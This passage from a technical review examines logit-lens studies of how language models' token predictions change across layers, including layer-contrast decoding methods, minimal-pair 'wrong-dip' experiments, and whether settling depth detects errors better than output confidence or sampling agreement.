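The code for an earlier version of the paper normalised the last layer's vector after the software had already done so, a mistake that anyone using a lens could repeat. In Qwen2.5 3B, the top token from this vector matched the model's real top token only 16% of the time, compared with 98% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson withdrew their conclusion that the models fell into two types, one of which hardly responded to the edit. With the mistake and several other problems fixed, the edit recovered 91% of the failures in Qwen2.5 3B.

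Models that describe images also show late changes. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's description of a black apple. "Black" became the top token around layer 17 and remained the top token until the last two layers, when "red" replaced it. "Red" never ranked first in the separate output of any attention block or MLP, but built up gradually over many layers. Lyu and colleagues propose treating tokens with this pattern as unreliable. They do not extend the proposal to all late changes, because they found late changes in correct outputs too.

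### Contrasting layers and skipping them

Two methods for reducing factual errors use differences between layers, but they rest on nearly opposite assumptions about the late layers. The first is DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), in which Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) assume that late layers add factual knowledge. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" has a similar probability throughout the network because it is a plausible kind of answer, while the probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises in the later layers. A token that has gained probability should therefore be more trustworthy than one that was probable throughout.

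For each token it generates, DoLa picks the layer $M$ whose intermediate prediction differs most from the output by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, within a range of layers chosen on separate data. It then scores each candidate by

$$s(v) = \log \frac{p_L(v)}{q_M(v)},$$

and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability at the output are eligible, because a very unlikely token could otherwise win by rising from almost nothing.

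DoLa helps when late layers correct an answer, but hurts when they replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.5 at both layers, while Olympia, the correct answer, rises from 0.05 to 0.3. Ordinary decoding would favor Seattle. The ratios of later to earlier probability are 1 for Seattle and 6 for Olympia, so with no other eligible tokens DoLa gives Olympia 86%. Now suppose Olympia falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while Seattle rises from 0.05 to 0.5. DoLa would give Seattle 94%, compared with 63% if we rescaled the output probabilities of the two cities.

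Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on the first generation of LLaMA models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions for which LLaMA 7B gave the best answer the highest score rose from 26 to 32%. A second measure, the share of probability on true answers, rose from 41 to 64%, but part of that gain came from a scoring problem. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, ACL 2025) points out that the original evaluation summed $s(v)$ over an answer's tokens without first applying the softmax, which can favor or penalize longer answers. With the softmax, the second measure rose only to 52%, still a substantial gain.

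Da Silva and colleagues then tried DoLa on ten models from seven families. By the first TruthfulQA measure, it improved two, LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B. It left five unchanged and made three worse, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44% to 39%. These results use the best settings they found for each model, so any bias in them probably favors DoLa.

A possible explanation is that, in the intermediate predictions on TruthfulQA, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers were both low in the early layers and began to rise at the same layer. If two candidates have the same probability at layer $M$, dividing by it leaves their order unchanged, so DoLa can't correct a wrong answer. The pattern in the Seattle example may occur for some questions, but these models don't generally reach their answers that way.

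The second method reduces the influence of certain late layers. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, found that leaving out some of the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA. Their method, DeLask, looks for layers where the prediction changes direction. If $\delta_\ell = q_\ell - q_{\ell-1}$ is the change in the intermediate prediction at layer $\ell$, its drift is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

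$$c_\ell = \frac{\delta_\ell \cdot \delta_{\ell-1}}{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert\,\lVert\delta_{\ell-1}\rVert}.$$

When the drift falls below a threshold, DeLask blends the layer's vector with the one before it:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + (1-\alpha)h_{\ell-1}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta c_\ell}}.$$

At the best settings, a threshold of −0.15 and $\beta = 0.01$, the method about halves the update of every flagged layer, however strong the reversal. A stronger reversal is meant to lower $\alpha$ and so weaken the layer more, but at these settings $\alpha$ stays between 0.497 and 0.500 for all flagged layers.

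The drift also doesn't depend on whether a change improves the answer. Suppose two answers, one right and one wrong, start with equal probability. The wrong one rises to 80% at the next layer, and the right one rises to 90% at the layer after that. These changes point in exactly opposite directions, so the drift at the later layer is −1, and DeLask would weaken the layer that corrected the answer.

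In Llama 3 8B, DeLask improved on ordinary decoding by 0.2 to 2.0 points on nine measures, but Li, You and colleagues give no margin of error. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, which they also used to compare settings. The TruthfulQA baseline is 39.72% in one of their tables and 27.72% in another, probably a misprint. DoLa scored below ordinary decoding on all nine measures, which supports the doubts about it.

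### Suppressing a forbidden word

Some answers are right only because the late layers change them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied what happens when a model is told not to use a word that would naturally come next. The model had 28 layers, numbered from 0, and the forbidden word had almost no probability before layer 22. The word's probability then climbed until about layer 25 and fell when the model obeyed, but kept climbing when it disobeyed.

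On this task, a late reversal is a sign of success. The model failed when the forbidden word's probability rose and no later layer lowered it. A rule that flagged every answer with a late change would therefore flag successes more often than failures.

### Deng's minimal pairs

The most detailed study of changes from wrong to right is *Wrong Before Right*, a July 2026 preprint by Deng, an independent researcher working alone. Deng began with 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element. Of these, 200 reverse a value, 48 add an explicit negation and 30 concern permission. A second set has 200 pairs that swap who does something and who it happens to, which Deng calls role binding.

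The invented prompts "The switch is on, so the lamp is" and "The switch is not on, so the lamp is", with candidates "lit" and "dark", illustrate the difference-in-differences margin $\Delta_\ell$. If "lit" leads by 1.0 logits in the first prompt and by 1.6 in the second at a middle layer, the margin there is 1.0 − 1.6 = −0.6. It is negative because the negation increased the lead of "lit" when it should have reduced it. At the output, "lit" leads by 4 in the first prompt and trails by 3 in the second, so the margin is 4 − (−3) = 7. The middle layer counts as an excursion toward the wrong answer, or "wrong-dip", even though the right candidate leads there in the first prompt, so a dip does not mean that the model would have answered both prompts wrongly.

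Deng reports 17 models in the summary, but the main table lists nine pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, or 18 in total. They come from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model decided at least 97% of the test pairs correctly, but on average the logit lens showed dips in the middle layers.

The dips could have been an artefact of the lens. A tuned lens trained on Deng's type of prompt made them smaller, but they returned with one trained on general text. Deng concludes that the first lens had learned the pattern and removed it. But the first lens might instead have corrected a misreading, so comparing lenses can't show whether the dips are an artefact.

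Transplantation gives better evidence than the raw lens. Deng copied vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, ran the rest of the model and measured which candidate it favored. In several Qwen models, the vectors still pushed the output toward the wrong candidate. In Llama, the raw lens gave a dip of 0.72, but transplantation gave only 0.023, so most of the apparent preference for the wrong answer disappeared when the model's later layers processed the vectors. Deng therefore uses transplantation for all comparisons between model families.

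The dips that survived were small on average. Deng reports average dips, measured by transplantation, of 0.16 for the first set of pairs and 0.47 for role binding in Qwen2.5 7B. If these are differences in logits, like the lens margin, they change the relative odds by factors of 1.2 and 1.6. Averages this small don't support the statement in Deng's summary that the middle layers commit to the wrong answer, although individual pairs may have had much larger dips.

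Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on the dips. It enlarged them by 0.14 to 0.18 in the four Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters and by 0.06 in Mistral 7B. It reduced them by 0.03 in Llama 3 8B. With nine models tested, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. These differences were not visible in the models' outputs.

### What happens when the late layers are weakened

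If late layers correct an earlier preference, weakening those layers should bring the wrong answer back, especially where the dip was large. Deng scaled down the updates from the last 15% of layers, in some runs to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on the first set of pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. The table compares the one-third of pairs with the largest dips to the one-third with the smallest.

| Model and pairs | Flipped, largest dips | Flipped, smallest dips |
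|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, role binding | 29.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first set | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0% |

The contrast is large, but part of it follows from the definitions. If the last 15% of layers add nothing, the model's output is the logit-lens reading at 85% of the depth, so a pair flips only if that reading disagrees with the normal output. Deng looks for dips between 25 and 90% of the depth, so every pair that flips here must have a dip. The result still shows which decisions depend on the last layers, but at the strongest setting it adds little independent evidence about why they do.

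The table also shows that seven in ten of the role-binding pairs with the largest dips kept their answer without the last 15% of layers. This fits Deng's lens readings, in which the last disagreement with the output came on average at 55 to 59% of the depth, even in the largest models. Much of the correction therefore happens soon after the middle of the network.

Compression is a less circular test because it damages layers without removing them. Deng replaced the weights of late MLPs with simpler approximations. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, pairs with large dips were 3 to 7 times as likely to flip as pairs with small ones. When Deng did the same to the middle MLPs of those models, flips were not significantly related to dips. But in other tests, damage to the middle layers did affect pairs with large dips more, such as when Deng removed half of the middle MLPs' channels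 in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Large dips may therefore mark decisions that are sensitive to structural damage in general, not only to damage in the late layers.

Dips did not predict two other kinds of failure: errors from quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits, and sensitivity to changes at the beginning of the prompt. At 3 bits, many answers flipped, but the rank correlation between dips and flips was close to zero in all four models tested. Gentler quantization caused few failures, and the size of the final margin predicted them better than dips did. For sensitivity to the changed beginning, the rank correlation with dip size was about 0.08 in the smallest model. Across 12 models the correlation was −0.58, so models with larger dips tended to be less sensitive. These negative results make it less likely that large dips simply pick out answers that any change would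 overturn.

Most of this evidence comes from prompts where the model only has to rank two candidates. When Deng asked for freely written answers to 96 short scenarios, Qwen2.5 7B got 69% of the pairs right and Llama 3 8B got 54%. Removing the contribution of the late layers then flipped 50% of the pairs with large dips and 36% of those with small ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Scoring the full phrases of the answer options instead gave 48% and 0% in Qwen, but the definitions overlap again for such scores. It is not yet known how well dips predict failures in ordinary written answers.

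### Training the dip away

Deng also tried to remove the dip by fine-tuning. One version trained only on the correct outputs. Another added a penalty whenever the logit lens showed a wrong preference between 30% and 85% of the model's depth. Because the penalty acts on lens readings, Deng measured the result by transplantation instead of the lens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy before compression was between 97% and 100% in all three cases, and the accuracies after training are averages over three runs.

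| Training | Dip by transplantation | Accuracy after compressing the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.230 | 69.6% |
| Right outputs only | 0.378 | 87.2% |
| Right outputs and penalty | 0.068 | 94.3% |

The penalty reduced the dip and gave the highest accuracy after compression. It did better than training on outputs alone in all three runs, and the difference was significant in two. But the dip can't fully explain accuracy after compression, because training on outputs alone made the dip larger and still raised that accuracy by almost 18 points. The dip helps show which answers are fragile within a model, but it does not rank differently trained versions of the model by fragility.

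### What a reversal signals

A reversal means that the output depends on layers after the change. A reversal alone doesn't show which of the two answers is right. In Halawi and colleagues' prompts with false labels, the later answer was often wrong, while the final answers of Deng's models were right on at least 97% of the pairs. Each model therefore made at most eight errors among the first 278 pairs, too few to tell whether dips were larger on the pairs a model got wrong.

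In ordinary text, late corrections may be more common than late mistakes. In Balogh's study of GPT-2 Small, for example, the final MLP moved the correct token into first place about twice as often as out of it at highly predictable positions. That ratio will differ between models and tasks, and false examples in a prompt could reverse it.

Dependence on late layers matters most to people who plan to skip or compress them. An early-exit program that stops before the answer changes outputs the earlier answer, and compressing the late layers may also bring it back. Returning to the earlier answer would correct some of GPT-J's errors on false examples, but it would also turn some of Qwen's correct answers about who did what to whom into errors.

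## Whether the signal can be used to detect errors

A detector based on settling depth needs to be compared with signals that are easier to get. The model's output distribution gives a probability and an entropy for every token, and sampling several answers to a question requires no access to the model's internal vectors. Most studies that compare such signals on the same answers leave out settling depth, so there is little direct evidence of how well it performs against them.

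### Compared with the output's own confidence

Huang and colleagues made the closest comparison. They tested six signals on 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each of two instruction-tuned models. The models gave every answer with at least 95% confidence. The table shows the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the last layer | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.66 | 0.72 |
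| Growth of the top token's lead from the middle layers to the late ones | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Top token's lead at the last layer | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Settling depth (lasting match) | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Output entropy and probability detected errors better than settling depth in both models, even though selecting only very confident answers removed most of the variation in output confidence. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a detector that uses both depth and entropy does better than one that uses entropy alone.

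The figures for agreement are doubtful. The paper also reports that agreement detected 95% of errors with false alarms in 8% of cases in Mistral and none in Qwen, which would require AUROCs of at least 0.87 and 0.95. The choice of errors may have worsened agreement's results too. For their layer analysis, Huang and colleagues kept only wrong answers that the model repeated in at least five samples. If they used the same errors in this comparison, agreement was unlikely to detect them.

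Even last-layer entropy, the best of these signals, has limited practical value on confident answers. Huang and colleagues used it to discard the least certain 20% of confident answers, which raised accuracy among the remaining answers from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. It follows that about 38% of the discarded Mistral answers and 48% of the discarded Qwen answers were wrong, so more than half of the discarded answers were correct.

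Meng and colleagues tested depth together with an output signal on long solutions, again by choosing one of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 16 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Criterion | MATH500 | DeepMind500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 68.4 | 46.5 | 34.3 |
| Last-layer entropy | 68.7 | 47.9 | 36.9 |
| Entropy-collapse depth | 63.2 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
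| Log-probability and collapse depth | 71.6 | 54.8 | 36.2 |

Depth was the worst criterion by itself, but adding it to log-probability improved results on all three benchmarks. This is the best available evidence that depth contains information the output does not. The 8.3-point gain on DeepMind500 is surprisingly large, because the depth term can only outweigh small differences in log-probability, and two long solutions usually differ by more. Meng and colleagues also expect depth to add little to a single choice among 16 solutions. They did not combine log-probability with last-layer entropy, so a second signal from the output may have worked equally well.

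### Compared with agreement among samples

Semantic entropy is the usual measure of agreement among a model's answers. A program samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups. If a model answers "Paris" eight times and "Lyon" twice, the semantic entropy is low, even if the wording varies.

Semantic entropy can be much better than the probability of a single answer at detecting errors, but the advantage depends on the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compared both with two classifiers trained on hidden states. For Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 and answer probability 0.66, while the classifiers had 0.72 and 0.81. On a set of medical questions, semantic entropy and answer probability both scored 0.69, and the classifiers scored 0.63 and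 0.64. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) measured how much information about correctness a trained classifier could extract at several stages, from the internal vectors to the meaning of the sampled answers. At the last stage, semantic entropy captured most of what the classifier could extract.

Sampling can't expose an error that the model repeats every time. Huang and colleagues found that 68% of the confident errors in instruction-tuned models were of this kind, and that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in instruction-tuned ones. Settling depth did little or no better than guessing on confident answers like these, where a signal from inside a single run would be most valuable.

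### Classifiers trained on readings from many layers

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared several internal signals on TriviaQA and MMLU, using six open-weight models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For each kind of signal, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the model's answer was right. The logit-lens classifiers used four measurements from every layer: the entropy of the intermediate prediction, the rank of the output token, its negative log-probability, and whether that token was among the few that together hold most of the probability. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models.

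| Input to the classifier | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens readings | 0.75–0.85 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Tuned-lens readings (Llama models only) | 0.78–0.85 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Internal vector at the best layer | 0.62–0.77 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Change in the prediction at each MLP | 0.72–0.77 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Model's stated confidence in its answer | 0.51–0.78 | 0.50–0.63 |

Liu and colleagues say that the internal vectors do nearly as well as the logit-lens readings. That is roughly true of accuracy, but the logit-lens readings had a higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison is uneven because the vectors came from one layer at the first token of the answer. The paper's headline accuracy of about 75% is also less impressive when compared with always guessing "right". For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, that guess would have been correct 70% of the time, while the classifier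 that used internal vectors was correct 76% of the time.

A classifier could derive a settling depth from the ranks, but Liu and colleagues did not test settling depth itself as a score. In their analysis on TriviaQA, the most important inputs were the entropy and log-probability at the last layer, which measure output confidence. Classifiers that used only the earlier layers nevertheless did better than those that used only the last layer. The earlier layers evidently contain useful information, though they also provided dozens of times as many inputs, including those from the layer just before the output.

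The input most similar to settling depth was how much each MLP changed the prediction, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the lens readings before and after it. This shows where the prediction is still changing. It worked fairly well on TriviaQA but was close to chance on MMLU, so a detector built on it for one type of question could fail on another.

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) applies the logit lens at every layer to the residual stream, the attention block's update and the MLP's update, and keeps only the entropies, which gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer. A small neural network trained on these numbers had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four datasets. On the same data, the average entropy of the output had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.74, and a classifier trained on internal vectors had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83.

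These results don't support the idea that errors settle early. In Yang and colleagues' account, wrong answers tend to stay uncertain for longer, and *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* likewise reports that wrong letters settle later. The high AUROCs may not carry over to a model's own mistakes, because on at least two of the four datasets Yang and colleagues took the labeled examples from the benchmark instead of grading the model's own answers. A model that reads a wrong answer it would never have given may be uncertain simply because the text is unexpected.

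Output confidence is an even weaker signal for finding the wrong words within an answer. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) tested this on two models that route each token through only some of their MLPs. Output entropy had an average AUROC of 0.54 in Gemma 4 26B and 0.64 in OLMoE, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for the best trained classifiers. There is room for a better signal, but it is unknown whether settling depth could provide it.

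### What a successful classifier may have learned

A classifier that receives readings from every layer can use anything in them that correlates with errors. This could be confidence at the output, the difficulty of the question or the kind of word the answer begins with. The same is true of Jiang and colleagues' classifier of probability curves. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the order of the layers matters, because these classifiers treat each layer as a separate column of numbers, and shuffling the columns in the same way for every answer would remove no information.

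Errors can be predicted to some extent before any token prediction has begun to settle, at least in models that answer questions about images. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict errors in eight such models before the models generated any of the answer. Classifiers that used the last layer's vector at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 in seven of the eight models. Those that used only the averaged image features, taken before the language model processed them, still reached 0.61 to 0.79. There are no intermediate token predictions at that point, so settling can't explain the second result. The classifiers may instead have learned which kinds of image lead to errors, since the 10,000 examples came from six benchmarks that test different weaknesses.

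Very high scores call for particular caution. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), classifiers trained on internal vectors had AUROCs of at least 0.997 on TruthfulQA in all three models tested, while agreement among samples did no better than chance. But the spread of attention in the first layer already gave AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.94, and the model can hardly have checked a fact by then. More likely, the right and wrong examples differ in their wording, and a classifier could learn that difference without detecting any failure in the model's computation.

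### Commitment and correctness

An internal state can also show how strongly a model is committed to an answer without showing whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, separated the two with a two-phase task. A model first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to either commit to it, by showing it to a user, or say "I don't know". Commitment here means a decision about what to do with an answer and is unrelated to the layer at which a token settles.

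Kumaran trained linear probes on the internal vectors of Gemma 4 31B for 2,000 four-option questions. The vectors came from the first phase, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. The table gives the highest AUROC across layers.

| Position of the vector | Whether the answer was right | Whether the model later committed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Just after the answer | 0.66 | 0.94 |

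The later decision explained 49% of the variation in the commitment probe's output that remained after accounting for correctness. Correctness explained only about 6% of the variation in the other probe's output after the same kind of adjustment. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles (cosine −0.01). The pattern was similar in Gemma 3 27B.

Some gap between predicting a model's decision to commit to an answer and predicting whether the answer is correct is to be expected, because the model makes the decision itself, while correctness also depends on facts it may not have learned. Kumaran therefore tested whether stated confidence was just a noisy estimate of correctness. Across four models and two datasets, he removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's log-probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision to commit (median AUROC 0.64),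 but not correctness (0.49). The log-probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence stated on a scale of ten labels.

This study used neither a lens nor a settling measure, but it suggests how an early-settling answer could mislead an observer. If settling depth reflects how firmly the model holds its answer, it could be a better predictor of whether the model will defend the answer than of whether the answer is true. Researchers could test this by measuring settling depth in the first phase of Kumaran's task and comparing its AUROC for predicting each outcome.

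Log-probability was less reliable in models that reason in writing before they answer. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability in four of the seven combinations for which Kumaran had both measures. By the time such a model writes its answer, the preceding text has often pushed that answer's probability close to 1, so an error signal may have to come from earlier tokens.

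### What an AUROC of 0.6 means in practice

Several of the settling results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.6, including entropy-collapse depth in Meng and colleagues' solutions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and that a detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let $d$ be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and let $\Phi(x)$ be the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Then

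$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad d = \sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.6) \approx 0.36.$$

If we accept false alarms on 20% of the right answers, the threshold lies 0.84 standard deviations above their average. The share of wrong answers above it is

$$1 - \Phi(0.84 - 0.36) \approx 0.31.$$

The detector catches about 94 of the 300 wrong answers and raises 140 false alarms. Of the 234 answers it flags, 40% are wrong, compared with 30% of answers flagged at random. The next table shows how these results change with the AUROC at the same false-alarm rate.

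| AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Accuracy of the unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94 | 140 | 40% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 138 | 140 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 191 | 140 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 250 | 140 | 64% | 92% |

Discarding every answer flagged by a detector with an AUROC of 0.6 would remove almost a quarter of the answers and raise the accuracy of the rest from 70% to 73%. The flags are less reliable when errors are rarer. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would catch about 16 of them and wrongly flag 190 correct ones, so about 8% of its flags would be right.

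A weak signal could still be worth adding to a stronger one. Suppose output confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 and settling depth one of 0.6. If the two scores are independent among right answers and among wrong answers, the best combination has a distance of

$$d = \sqrt{0.95^2 + 0.36^2} \approx 1.02,$$

which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Depth adds about 0.01 in this favorable case. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.38 within each group, it adds nothing at all. These figures assume normal scores, and real scores could combine better or worse, but they show why an AUROC of 0.6 for depth alone says little about its value to someone who already has output confidence.

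### A fair test

None of the published comparisons settles whether depth improves on cheaper signals. A test that could do so would take these steps, in this order:

1. Choose the lens, the settling measure and its thresholds before looking at the test answers. The choice should include a direction. Researchers who are free to decide afterwards whether early or late settling indicates an error can turn an AUROC of 0.4 into one of 0.6.

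2. Compare right and wrong samples of the same question, so that depth can't get credit for recognising hard questions. For each question with at least one right and one wrong sample, calculate the AUROC, then average over questions. For single-token answers, the comparison has to use different wordings of the question instead.

3. Control for length and for the type of token, for example by comparing numbers only with numbers and names only with names.

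4. Add depth to a model that already contains output confidence. For sample $i$ of question $q$, one such model is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} = a_q + b_1 C_i + b_2 \log T_i + b_3 K_i + b_4 D_i,$$

where $C$ is output confidence, $T$ is length, $K$ is the share of tokens in formulas and $D$ is settling depth. The constant $a_q$ absorbs the difficulty of the question. The result that matters is how much the term $b_4 D_i$ improves predictions for samples that played no part in fitting the model. Where several samples are available anyway, their agreement belongs in the model too.

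5. Test the fitted detector on new tasks and on model families that it has never seen. There is no $a_q$ for a new question, so this version has to do without it. All samples and all wordings of a question must be on the same side of the split, or a classifier can succeed by recognising the question.

6. Report results for individual answers. These should include the AUROC with and without depth, and the number of errors caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. The margins of error should come from resampling whole questions instead of single solutions. Correlations across groups can't replace these figures.

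### Costs

Commercial services rarely give access to a model's weights or to the internal vectors that a lens needs. Kumaran could calculate log-probabilities for GPT-4o, a closed model, but had to use the open-weight Gemma models to study internal states.

The lens also needs one unembedding for each layer and token. In Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each unembedding takes about 525 million multiplications. Decoding all 31 layers before the last one takes about 16 billion, roughly twice as many as the model needs to produce the token. To reduce the computation, a detector for short answers might decode only the first token, and one for multiple-choice questions needs only the rows of the unembedding that belong to the options.

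Running time can grow by a much smaller proportion than the amount of arithmetic, because a program can process all the tokens of a finished text at once, while the model has to generate them one by one. Meng and colleagues decoded 7 of 28 layers and measured increases in running time of 3.3% when choosing among finished solutions and 8.8% in their sampling method. By comparison, checking agreement among ten samples requires generating about ten times as much text as a single answer.

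Recalibrating the signal for each model may be the larger burden. Answers settled much later in Huang and colleagues' instruction-tuned Qwen than in their instruction-tuned Mistral, so a cut-off chosen for one model would be useless in the other. In Yang and colleagues' study, the most informative layer changed with both the model and the dataset. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, the best type of classifier differed between the two models. Each new model would therefore need its own set of answers marked right or wrong, which researchers could also use to calibrate the output probability or train a classifier on the internal vectors.
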